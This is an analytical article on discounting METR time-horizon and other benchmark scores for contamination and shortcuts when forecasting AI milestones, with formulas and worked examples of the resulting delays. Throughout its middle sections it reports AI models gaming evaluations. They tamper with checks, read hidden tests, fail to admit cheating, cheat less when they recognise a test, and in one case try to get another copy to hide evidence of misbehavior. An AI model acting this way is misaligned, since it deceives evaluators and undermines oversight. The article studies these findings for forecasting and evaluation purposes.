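# How AI timeline forecasts change when benchmark scores are discounted for contamination and shortcuts

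## What timeline models are and where benchmark scores enter them

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, such as writing software without human programmers or running AI research by itself. Some forecasts collect expert opinions or prediction market prices. Others use a timeline model, which calculates a date or a spread of dates for the milestone from measured trends and stated assumptions. Many of these trends are in scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks used to compare AI systems. If the scores overstate what the systems can do, dates based on them are probably too early. How much too early depends on how the model uses the scores, which differs considerably between kinds of model.

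### Three kinds of model

The simplest timeline models extrapolate a trend. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of task that each new AI system can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A forecaster plots these lengths, called "time horizons", against the systems' release dates, fits a trend and extends it until it reaches a length that seems sufficient for the milestone. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, draws a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons and extends it to the dates at which it crosses a working day (8 hours), week (40), month (167) and year (2,000). A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon always takes the same number of months to double, which is called the doubling time. The forecast date therefore depends only on today's horizon, the doubling time and the horizon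 chosen for the milestone.

Compute-based models instead project from trends in processing power, hardware investment and the computing capacity used for training, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organization RAND, describes them. In outline, the modeler projects how much computation developers will be able to use for training in each future year and multiplies it by the expected gains from better algorithms. The modeler then compares the product, called effective compute, with an estimate of how much the milestone needs. These models can also take task length into account. Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra's "bio-anchors" framework, an early model of this kind, related training compute to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks an AI would need to handle to transform the world, according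 to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

A dated scenario is a story that assigns dates to future events. The best known is AI 2027, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, in which an AI that outdoes the best human programmers arrives in 2027. A calculation supports the story's central date. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) simulated the arrival of such an AI in two ways. One extends METR's trend, and the other starts from the date at which AI systems level off near the top of a test called RE-Bench.

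Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder (SC). To reach this milestone, a company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must, on average, complete the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include implementing experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later built the AI Futures Model around a different milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), which is reached when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AC does not require a thirtyfold speed advantage, so SC and AC dates are not interchangeable, and a reader who compares them directly may mistake a change of milestone for a change in the forecasters' views.

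### How METR arrives at a time horizon

An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that METR estimates the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR has people and AI models attempt the same tasks. Each task has written instructions, usually some starting files, and a program that scores the result automatically.

METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians, puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task. For 29% of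 the tasks, METR had no usable timing and relied on an expert's estimate. Timings are scarcest for the long tasks, which matter most for forecasts. METR (2026) had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more.

Then the AI models attempt the tasks on their own, with the same instructions and tools. METR ran each model about eight times on each task in the original study and now runs it six times. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance. Many tasks are similar (a small crossword and a slightly bigger one, for instance), so METR groups them into families and gives each task in a large family less weight.

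METR records which tasks each model passes and fails. Models pass most tasks that are a few seconds long and fail most of the longest ones. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to each model's results, in which the predicted chance of success depends on the difference between the logarithm of the model's horizon and the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. Lifland and Jurkovic use the 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

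A model that succeeds on half of its attempts at two-hour tasks can succeed consistently on some of those tasks and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

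People also misread a horizon as the length of time a model can work unattended, but models usually finish the tasks they pass several times faster than a person would. The hours come from METR's contractors, who had no prior knowledge of the code or the project, so an employee who knew both would be quicker. The measurement is also rough. According to a METR note by one of the study's main authors, the error bars on a horizon have historically run to a factor of about two in each direction. Using an ordinary average of the human times instead of the geometric mean would by itself increase the task lengths by about 25%. A modest overstatement would therefore be hard to spot in any one model's horizon.

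### What the test suite holds

METR's original suite of March 2025 had 170 tasks. Version 1.1, from January 2026, has 228, in 79 families, and draws on three collections.

Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). One is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes a person about nine minutes. Another is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, with only a few examples to show the rules, which takes just under an hour. An eight-hour task is to use graphics chips to get a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies. The shortest tasks come from a collection that METR wrote to measure early models, which could not do longer tasks. These take a person between one and 30 seconds, and a typical one is to pick, from four file names, the file most likely to contain a password.

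RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) is the third collection and also a standalone benchmark. It has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. In the podcast interview AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein describes one in which the contestant receives a neural network with scrambled embeddings, the numbers that represent its input, and has to work out how to restore them. RE-Bench is scored on a continuous scale, so forecasters can track the score by itself over time. The median person reaches 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In METR's suite, however, each RE-Bench problem is treated as an eight-hour task, and the pass mark is the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

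METR labels any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on version 1.1 of the suite, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost everything in it. METR published measurements from a successor suite in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the news report *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and most of the human times for the new suite are estimates.

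### Contamination and shortcuts

Benchmark inflation is the amount by which a benchmark score overstates the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Its two main sources require different remedies.

Contamination occurs when test tasks, their solutions or close copies are in a model's training data, so the model can pass by recall. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, takes its tasks from open-source projects such as the web toolkit Django. The human programmers' fixes are public too, so a model trained on a project's later code may have already seen the answer. METR keeps most of its own tasks unpublished to reduce the chance that developers train on them, by accident or on purpose.

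A model takes a shortcut, which researchers also call cheating or reward hacking, when it passes a task's check during the test in a way the task's designer did not intend. For example, if the task is to speed up a program and a script times the result, a model can pass by tampering with the script's clock instead of speeding up the program. Lifland and Jurkovic left one RE-Bench problem out of their forecast because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, "reliably cheats" at it, and METR had not found a prompt that would stop it.

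Keeping a benchmark secret helps against contamination but does little about shortcuts, since a model can find a hole in a scoring program it has never seen before. Shortcuts are easier to detect, though, because they leave a trace in the record of the run, while recall of a leaked solution may look exactly like skill. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs from these records, and several human reviewers then decide which runs to re-score. For version 1.1, it also revised or removed tasks for faults that included being easy to exploit. METR's published horizons therefore already include some correction for shortcuts, so any further discount for shortcuts should cover only what the reviewers missed.

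### Which inputs come from benchmarks

The table sorts the main inputs of each kind of model by where forecasters get them.

| Kind of model | Inputs from benchmarks | Inputs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon extrapolation | Starting level (the latest horizon); growth rate (the doubling time) | Threshold (the horizon that the milestone requires); the lead of companies' internal models over public ones; the time needed to make AI cheap and fast enough |
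| Compute-based | Algorithmic progress; the link between effective compute and ability | Spending on chips; the price and performance of chips; the length of training runs |
| Dated scenario (AI 2027) | The starting level and growth rate of the horizon; RE-Bench scores and the date at which they level off | Forecasters' judgment of most of the gaps between passing tests and doing the real job; the assumption that no war, pandemic or government slowdown intervenes |

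Some entries are harder to classify than others. The threshold is a judgment, but it is expressed in the benchmark's own units and can already include a discount. Lifland's median view was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about six months on real work, with the best people setting the times. For an extrapolated version of METR's tasks, with METR's way of timing people, Lifland raised the requirement to ten years. Much of that twentyfold difference presumably reflects how much tidier METR's tasks are than real jobs, with clear instructions and a checkable answer. A reader who then shortens the starting horizon because the tasks are tidy discounts for the same flaw twice. A discount for contamination or shortcuts is separate, because a model can pass a tidy task without either and still do badly in a job with vague goals.

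The forecast also combines different possible shapes of future growth. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. They based this partly on METR's data, in which horizons doubled faster from 2024 onward than over the whole period since 2019. They also argued that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month projects seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day projects. If shortcuts became more common in newer models, some of the faster doubling could be an artifact, but the argument about people would be unaffected.

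Benchmark inflation can affect compute-based forecasts through their estimates of algorithmic progress, even though it doesn't change how many chips a company has bought. Researchers commonly measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older model's score. If the newer model needs a third of the compute, the algorithms count as three times better, but if leaked answers supplied part of its score, the true gain is smaller.

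Scores can enter a timeline model a second time through uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up a group's work. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that better AI accelerates the research that produces the next AI, so an earlier date for one stage makes the later stages earlier too. They guess the uplift from AI systems at a stated benchmark level, such as how much faster algorithms will improve once AI systems have leveled off on RE-Bench. If a system reached that level partly through shortcuts, the forecast would include the speed-up before research had actually sped up.

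## Estimating how much the scores are inflated

METR's publications are the best source for a rough estimate of how much to discount a forecast for benchmark inflation, because METR checks its runs for shortcuts, keeps most of its tasks private and has compared test results with the judgment of people who would have to use the work. This evidence narrows the range of reasonable guesses about the inflation that remains in METR's published horizons, but doesn't measure it directly.

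### Shortcuts in METR's own tests

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on version 1.1 of its task suite. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In some runs the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers that it was not meant to see. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways, which differ only in how they treat these runs.

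| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each treatment involves a guess about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it could not have solved those tasks honestly, which is sometimes wrong because a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have done properly. Counting them as successes assumes that it always could have, which is much less plausible. Leaving them out probably inflates the estimate too, because models presumably cheat more on tasks they find hard, so many of the excluded runs would otherwise have been failures. It also left METR with no data for several of the long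 tasks that are most informative about the horizon, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five working years.

The estimates are so far apart because the suite has few long tasks, and none over 30 hours. A model that passes most of the longest tasks gives the fitted curve nothing to bend down towards, and the point where it crosses 50% can then lie almost anywhere beyond the end of the data. A horizon of 270 hours is an extrapolation to tasks nine times as long as any that METR ran. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and from the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of the best existing systems. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.)

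METR had the same problem on a smaller scale in April 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. According to a news report by Smith, METR estimated that model's horizon at about 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. The second figure is 2.3 times the first, compared with a ratio of at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.4 ratio is the better guide to how much ordinary cheating inflates a horizon, because both of its figures are below 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers the suite unreliable.

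A forecaster who starts from the published 5.7 or 11.3 hours should not divide by either ratio, because only the cheating that METR's reviewers missed calls for a further discount. Other benchmarks may need the full correction if their publishers report test pass rates without reading the records of the runs.

The evidence on how much cheating reviewers miss is mostly indirect. In its progress report for the summer of 2025, METR (2025) described how monitoring caught many cases of cheating by GPT-5. Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol was also fairly overt, and METR credited OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since doing so can teach a model to hide its intentions. This suggests that reviewers caught most of the cheating up to mid-2026. METR was less confident about later models. It wrote that if they showed far fewer bad tendencies, it would worry that they had learned to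 evade detection. It also noted that in incidents OpenAI had shared, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR was concerned with dangerous behavior in general, but hidden cheating would also inflate a model's measured time horizon.

### Cheating rates in newer models

METR warned in June 2025 that it was seeing "increasingly clear examples of reward hacking" on its tasks. A year later cheating was common. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

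The best models of late 2026 cheat much less, at least in tests that look for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI adds in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports independent figures that Gray Swan, an AI safety firm, published in December. Gray Swan ran each model five times on each of 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and four models with downloadable weights from 16.6% to 44.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The samples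 are small, so the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than METR does. One of its examples is an agent that freed up disk space by deleting a file another team was still using, which is bad behavior but would not necessarily raise a score on a METR task.

Low measured rates of shortcut-taking can be misleading, because some models behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice tested Claude models on a honeypot, a task with a deliberately obvious loophole. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

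Across a whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Both rates are several times Gray Swan's figures for the same models, though peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. peralice then ran Fable 5.2 on an ordinary coding task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The task's target score had been raised to be hard to reach honestly, and its scoring had flaws, which Fable 5.2 exploited. peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does and has mainly become better at recognizing honeypots.

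In a related study METR published the same month, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI investigators explore 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. METR's horizon tasks are capability tests, so a model that cheats less only where it suspects a trap could cheat much more often on them than on a honeypot benchmark. But METR's tasks may also contain fewer loopholes, and ones that are harder to find, which would reduce cheating. METR also notes that the prompts in its test software and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often models cheat, so even for the same model, two horizons measured with different prompts may include different amounts of cheating.

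### Public tasks and private tasks

The most useful evidence on contamination is a comparison that a METR researcher made in March 2026. About 15% of the tasks in version 1.1 of the suite have their instructions and solutions online. These public tasks include one of the 66 shortest tasks, 28 of the 157 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. METR asks developers not to train on them, but it can't stop them from doing so by accident. If leaked solutions were inflating the horizons, horizons calculated from the private tasks alone should be shorter than those from the full suite.

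For most models, METR found differences of only 5 to 10%, and some models did slightly better on the private tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model at the time, whose 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 80% horizons generally changed more, and for many recent models they fell. Lifland and Jurkovic base their forecast on the 80% horizon, so the 5 to 10% figure probably understates the inflation in the scores they use.

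Nearly all of the fall for Opus 4.6 came from RE-Bench. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had passed four of the RE-Bench problems in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of runs, while Opus 4.6 passed them in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Such a jump would be expected if the solutions had leaked into the newer model's training data. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. RE-Bench problems require a program or a model that performs as well as possible on some measure, and Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on this kind of optimization in other tests. The METR researcher concluded that the scores seem legitimate, and suspected that the episode mainly shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon.

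That reading seems the most likely, though the evidence for it rests partly on the developer's own claims. It also means the 40% is better treated as an upper limit on contamination from public tasks in the most affected model than as an estimate for models in general. Removing the public tasks removes all of RE-Bench, so the comparison changes the mix of tasks as well as the risk of a leak.

The comparison cannot detect contamination of the private tasks. METR tries to prevent it, for instance by requiring companies that host open models not to retain data from those tasks. Any contamination there would presumably be smaller than that from solutions anyone can download.

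### Whether developers could game the plot

A developer could also raise a model's horizon without seeing any task's solution. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post, explains how. During 2025 the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, and the task suite then had only 14 tasks of that length. The paper that introduced HCAST describes each of HCAST's tasks in an appendix, and most of those in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could generate similar practice tasks or buy them from a data supplier. Passing one or two more of the 14 tasks would noticeably raise the model's horizon.

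The post's author does not accuse anyone of doing this to look good on METR's chart. OpenAI has been open about training its coding models for exactly these skills, and it has other reasons to do so. The training raises the horizon regardless of the reason for it.

The author's best illustration is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes, although it passed roughly 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours. The fitted curve came out lower because the model failed every task that takes two to four hours. There were only six of these, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the author suspects that Anthropic was cautious about training its models on hacking. If so, the horizon reflects Anthropic's training priorities as much as Claude's ability to handle long tasks.

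The author also objected that the steady exponential growth may be a product of METR's method. The author could reproduce the trend using only each model's overall accuracy, the distribution of task lengths and a fixed slope for the curve, without knowing which tasks a model had passed.

METR staff replied in the comments, speaking for themselves. One had replaced the S-shaped curve with a cruder straight-line fit and still found exponential growth. On this account, growth is exponential because METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores on them rise at a roughly constant rate. Another, a co-author of the original study, disputed some of the post's claims but agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks was one of the main reasons people overrate time horizons. Another commenter pointed out that the trend does not depend on these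 few tasks alone, since it covers six years and researchers have found similar trends in other data. That was a fair point, but so was the reply that six years of history are weak evidence about the most recent stretch, which is the part forecasters extend.

METR later addressed part of the complaint. In version 1.1 of the suite, it increased the number of tasks expected to take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, so a single lucky pass now matters less. But the tasks still cover the topics that AI companies train for hardest.

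This kind of gaming mostly does not belong in the discount. A model that has practiced on thousands of security contests is good at them, and its passes on METR's contests are valid. The error arises when a forecaster treats the horizon as a measure of general ability, or of the ability that AI research requires. Training on near-copies of particular METR tasks is contamination as defined here and does belong in the discount, but outsiders can't easily tell the two apart. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, calls the apparent gains an unknown mixture of real improvement, hidden contamination and training aimed at benchmarks.

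### Passing the test without producing usable work

A model can pass a benchmark's tests without contamination or shortcuts and still produce work that isn't ready to use. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people grade the whole result than when it is scored automatically. In a 2025 comparison, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. When METR staff reviewed passing solutions as a project's maintainers would, they found none that was ready to use as it stood. The code usually did the main thing correctly but lacked tests or documentation, or fell short of the project's standards. METR estimated that a developer would need another 20 to 30 minutes to finish each solution, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take to do the whole task.

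In 2026 METR repeated the exercise on SWE-bench Verified, this time with the maintainers who decide which changes to accept in some of the benchmark's open-source projects. They reviewed patches, or proposed code changes, written by AI systems from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers said they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. METR's estimate accounts for maintainers also rejecting some human-written patches. Unlike human contributors, the AI systems could not respond to reviewers' comments, so the study does not show that the systems were unable to produce an acceptable patch.

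In the METR studies, the models passed the tests by the intended route, but the tests checked for less than the job requires. How much less depends on the job, since a maintainer of a widely used library may reject code that a researcher would run once and throw away. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that half of all passes are false and set the valid share, q, to 0.5.

Counting only half of a model's passes at every task length would also leave any real model without a 50% horizon, because even a model that passed everything would be scored as succeeding only half of the time. It would also treat some unfinished patches as failures, though a patch that needs another 20 minutes of work is worth much more than a failure.

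This correction fits most naturally in the threshold, and Lifland's ten-year threshold already includes much of it. The correction could also go into uplift, since code that needs fixing saves less time, and studies of how fast developers work with AI give more direct evidence of that.

The gap between passing tests and doing usable work had not closed by late 2026. In the November update from Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an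 employee, although Epoch's own index of benchmark results ranks two of the six above all other models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a large gap of the same kind in data on work inside OpenAI and Google. These results are strong evidence that a model with a long time horizon is not equivalent to an employee. They are weak evidence about q, because they could occur even if no model had cheated or seen the answers.

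### Low, middle and high discounts

Two numbers are enough to describe the discount on a METR horizon: q, the fraction of recorded passes that reflect the intended ability, and k, the factor by which to divide the horizon. Cheating rates can be used to estimate q. On tasks near its horizon, a model passes about half of its runs. Suppose that it cheats in 10% of its runs, that every cheating run passes the check and that METR's reviewers miss a third of them. Then a little over 3% of all runs are false passes. These make up about 7% of recorded passes, so q is about 0.93. The one-third miss rate is a guess, and q is quite sensitive to it.

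A small fall in q produces a large k because METR's fitted curves are shallow. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. If one in ten of its passes was false at every task length, its true success rate would be 50% where its recorded rate was about 56%. The fitted curve reaches 56% at about eight hours, so the true 50% horizon would be about eight hours and k would be 12 divided by 8, or 1.5. The other values of k in the table come from the same curve.

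| Discount | q | k | A 12-hour horizon becomes | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.97 | 1.1 | about 11 hours | Gray Swan's 4.1% cheating rate for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5; changes of 5 to 10% for most models on METR's private tasks |
| Middle | 0.9 | 1.5 | about 8 hours | Fable 5.2's rate of about 10% across peralice's honeypots, with some allowance for contamination |
| High | 0.8 | 2.4 | about 5 hours | Opus 5.5's rate of about 30% on the same honeypots; the factor of 2.3 between GPT-5.4's two horizons |

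The low value suits a forecaster who trusts METR's review and thinks the newest models mostly don't cheat. It would be the natural choice if METR's own cheating rates for these models turned out close to Gray Swan's.

The middle value is a compromise, justified partly because its two components, shortcuts and contamination, are both modest. Shortcuts alone give a q of 0.93 on the assumptions above, and adding as much contamination as METR found in most models lowers q to about 0.9. The result for Opus 4.6 on private tasks corresponds to a k of 1.7, slightly above the middle value. If METR is right that those scores were legitimate, a k of 1.7 is too harsh even for Opus 4.6, and more so for the models whose results hardly changed.

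The high value would be right only if models cheated on METR's tasks as often as Opus 5.5 does on honeypots and reviewers still missed a third of the cheating. It is also roughly the discount a published horizon would need if METR had let through as much cheating as it caught in GPT-5.4. That much undetected cheating is possible for a model that hides its shortcuts well, but it seems unlikely for the models of 2025, whose cheating was easier to spot.

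One could also argue for no discount, or for a k slightly below 1. METR's standard method counts every detected cheat as a failure, even on tasks the model could have solved honestly, which makes the published horizon too short. For a model that cheats often and gets caught, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, this error could shorten the horizon more than undetected cheating lengthens it. The 71-hour estimate is too uncertain to show how large this error is.

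These discounts do not cover errors in the human completion times or in the curve fitting. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the middle discount is smaller than the uncertainty already in the horizon. But undetected cheating and contamination can only make a horizon too long.

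## Converting a discount on scores into a delay in the forecast

To convert the valid share, q, into a delay, a forecaster works out how much shorter the true horizon is, then how many months of growth would make up the difference. The delay also depends on how the forecaster chose the milestone's threshold, because a threshold on METR's own scale may already allow for the inflation. The example here is Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

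### From the valid share to the horizon

On METR's fitted curve, a model's chance p of completing a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both numbers separately for each model. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

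p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the result is h. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so 1/β is about 1.68.

Now suppose that only a share q of the recorded passes is valid, and that q is the same for tasks of every length. The true success rate at each length is then q × p, which equals one half where p = 1/(2q). Putting that value into the formula gives

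true 50% horizon = h × (2q − 1)^(1/β)

The discount factor k is h divided by the true horizon, so k = (2q − 1)^(−1/β). For Opus 4.6, q = 0.9 gives a true horizon of about 8.2 hours, and q = 0.75 gives about 3.7 hours. At q = 0.5, 2q − 1 is zero, so no 50% horizon exists.

Removing a tenth of the passes therefore shortens the horizon by about a third, because recorded success falls slowly with task length. If β were 2 instead of about 0.6, the same q would shorten a 12-hour horizon only to about 10.7 hours. For small discounts, each percentage point of false passes shortens the 50% horizon by about 2/β percent, or 3.4% for Opus 4.6.

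*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a mechanism that could make horizons this sensitive. If a task has many steps and a model's errors on them are independent, the longest task it can finish half the time is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step. Cutting that rate from 1% to 0.5% therefore doubles the horizon, from about 69 steps to about 138.

A cruder conversion uses only the total score. Lewis (2026) found in *General capability* that each additional 6 percentage points on METR's suite go with about one doubling of the horizon. If a model passes 70% of the suite and a tenth of its passes are false, removing them lowers its score by 7 points, so k would be about 2.2. The formula gives 1.5 for the same q because it uses only success near the horizon, whereas the rule of thumb counts a lost pass on a one-minute task as a sign of lower general ability. The formula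 is better when the fitted curve is available.

### How far the slope can be trusted

The value of 1.68 for 1/β may be partly an artifact. METR edited the data to count Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had failed. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. A few surprising failures on easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve. Lewis suggests that METR's shortest tasks distinguish less sharply between strong and weak models than the HCAST tasks do, so a single curve fitted to both gets a slope in between.

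With the edited data, 1/β is about 1.1, so q = 0.9 gives a k of about 1.3. METR also tried a fit with the same slope for every model. That fit predicted results on held-out tasks better than the others METR compared, and it also gives a k of about 1.3. The middle discount of 1.5 is therefore probably somewhat high. Both fits also start from a shorter horizon of eight or nine hours, so a forecaster should take the horizon and the slope from the same fit.

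Re-scoring false passes as failures and refitting METR's curve would not give exactly the same result as the formula. The re-scoring would add failures on very short tasks, which would make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve gives the strongest models a longer 50% horizon. The refitted horizon could therefore fall by less than a third.

The discount is much larger for the 80% horizon than for the 50% horizon. The formula for the 80% horizon is h × (q/0.8 − 1)^(1/β). With q = 0.9, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 70 minutes to about 22, so k is 3.2, compared with 1.5 for the 50% horizon. With 1/β at 1.2, k would still be about 2.3. At q = 0.8, the model has no 80% horizon. Forecasters who extrapolate the 80% horizon, as Lifland and Jurkovic do, need the larger k.

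### From the horizon to the date

If the horizon doubles every D months, a model with horizon h reaches a threshold H after

T = D × log2(H/h) months

where log2(H/h) is the number of doublings between them. A level discount divides h by k and leaves the growth rate alone. It adds log2(k) doublings, so the date moves back by D × log2(k) months.

If the horizon is 12 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, a threshold ten doublings away is about 12,300 hours, or six working years, and the undiscounted forecast is 36 months. A k of 3.2, which corresponds to q = 0.75, adds 6 months, and the middle k of 1.5 adds 2.1 months. These delays depend on the doubling time but not on the distance to the threshold. With the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, a k of 1.5 would add about four months to a forecast of 70 months.

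Two months is small compared with the statistical error. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting the example from one end of that interval instead of the other moves the date by about 13 months.

A trend discount applies when inflation has been growing. The measured horizon is the true horizon multiplied by the inflation, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. In doublings per month,

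1/D_true = 1/D − 1/D_infl

where D_true is the doubling time of the true horizon and D_infl is the time that inflation takes to double. In the example, the measured horizon doubles 3.33 times a year. If inflation doubles once a year, the true horizon doubles only 2.33 times, or once every 5.1 months. Ten doublings then take about 51 months, 15 more than before. Unlike the level discount, this delay grows with the distance. For a threshold of one working month (167 hours), less than four doublings away, the same inflation adds only about six months.

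An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. For example, METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were much shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at a similar rate. ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of METR's human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, although some versions changed the horizons a great deal. One untested possibility was that METR's stronger contractors had worked on the harder tasks, which could have changed the doubling time because the error would grow with task length. Likewise, cheating at a constant rate inflates the horizons but changes the doubling time only if the rate differs between older and newer models or between shorter and longer tasks.

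### Combining the two discounts

A forecaster who believes that inflation has been growing must also believe that today's horizon is inflated. The combined formula is

T = D_true × (log2(H/h) + log2(k))

This limits the trend discount. If inflation had started from nothing and doubled every year for two years, today's k would be 4, well above the high discount of 2.4, so the 15-month delay is more of a stress test than an estimate. The table shows the delay in the 36-month example for several values of k, first if the inflation was always there and then if all of it built up steadily over the two years used to fit the trend.

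| q | k | Delay from the level discount alone | Delay if the inflation built up over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.5 months | 1.3 months |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 months | 5.8 months |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.5 months | 14 months |
| 0.75 | 3.2 | 6.0 months | 20 months |

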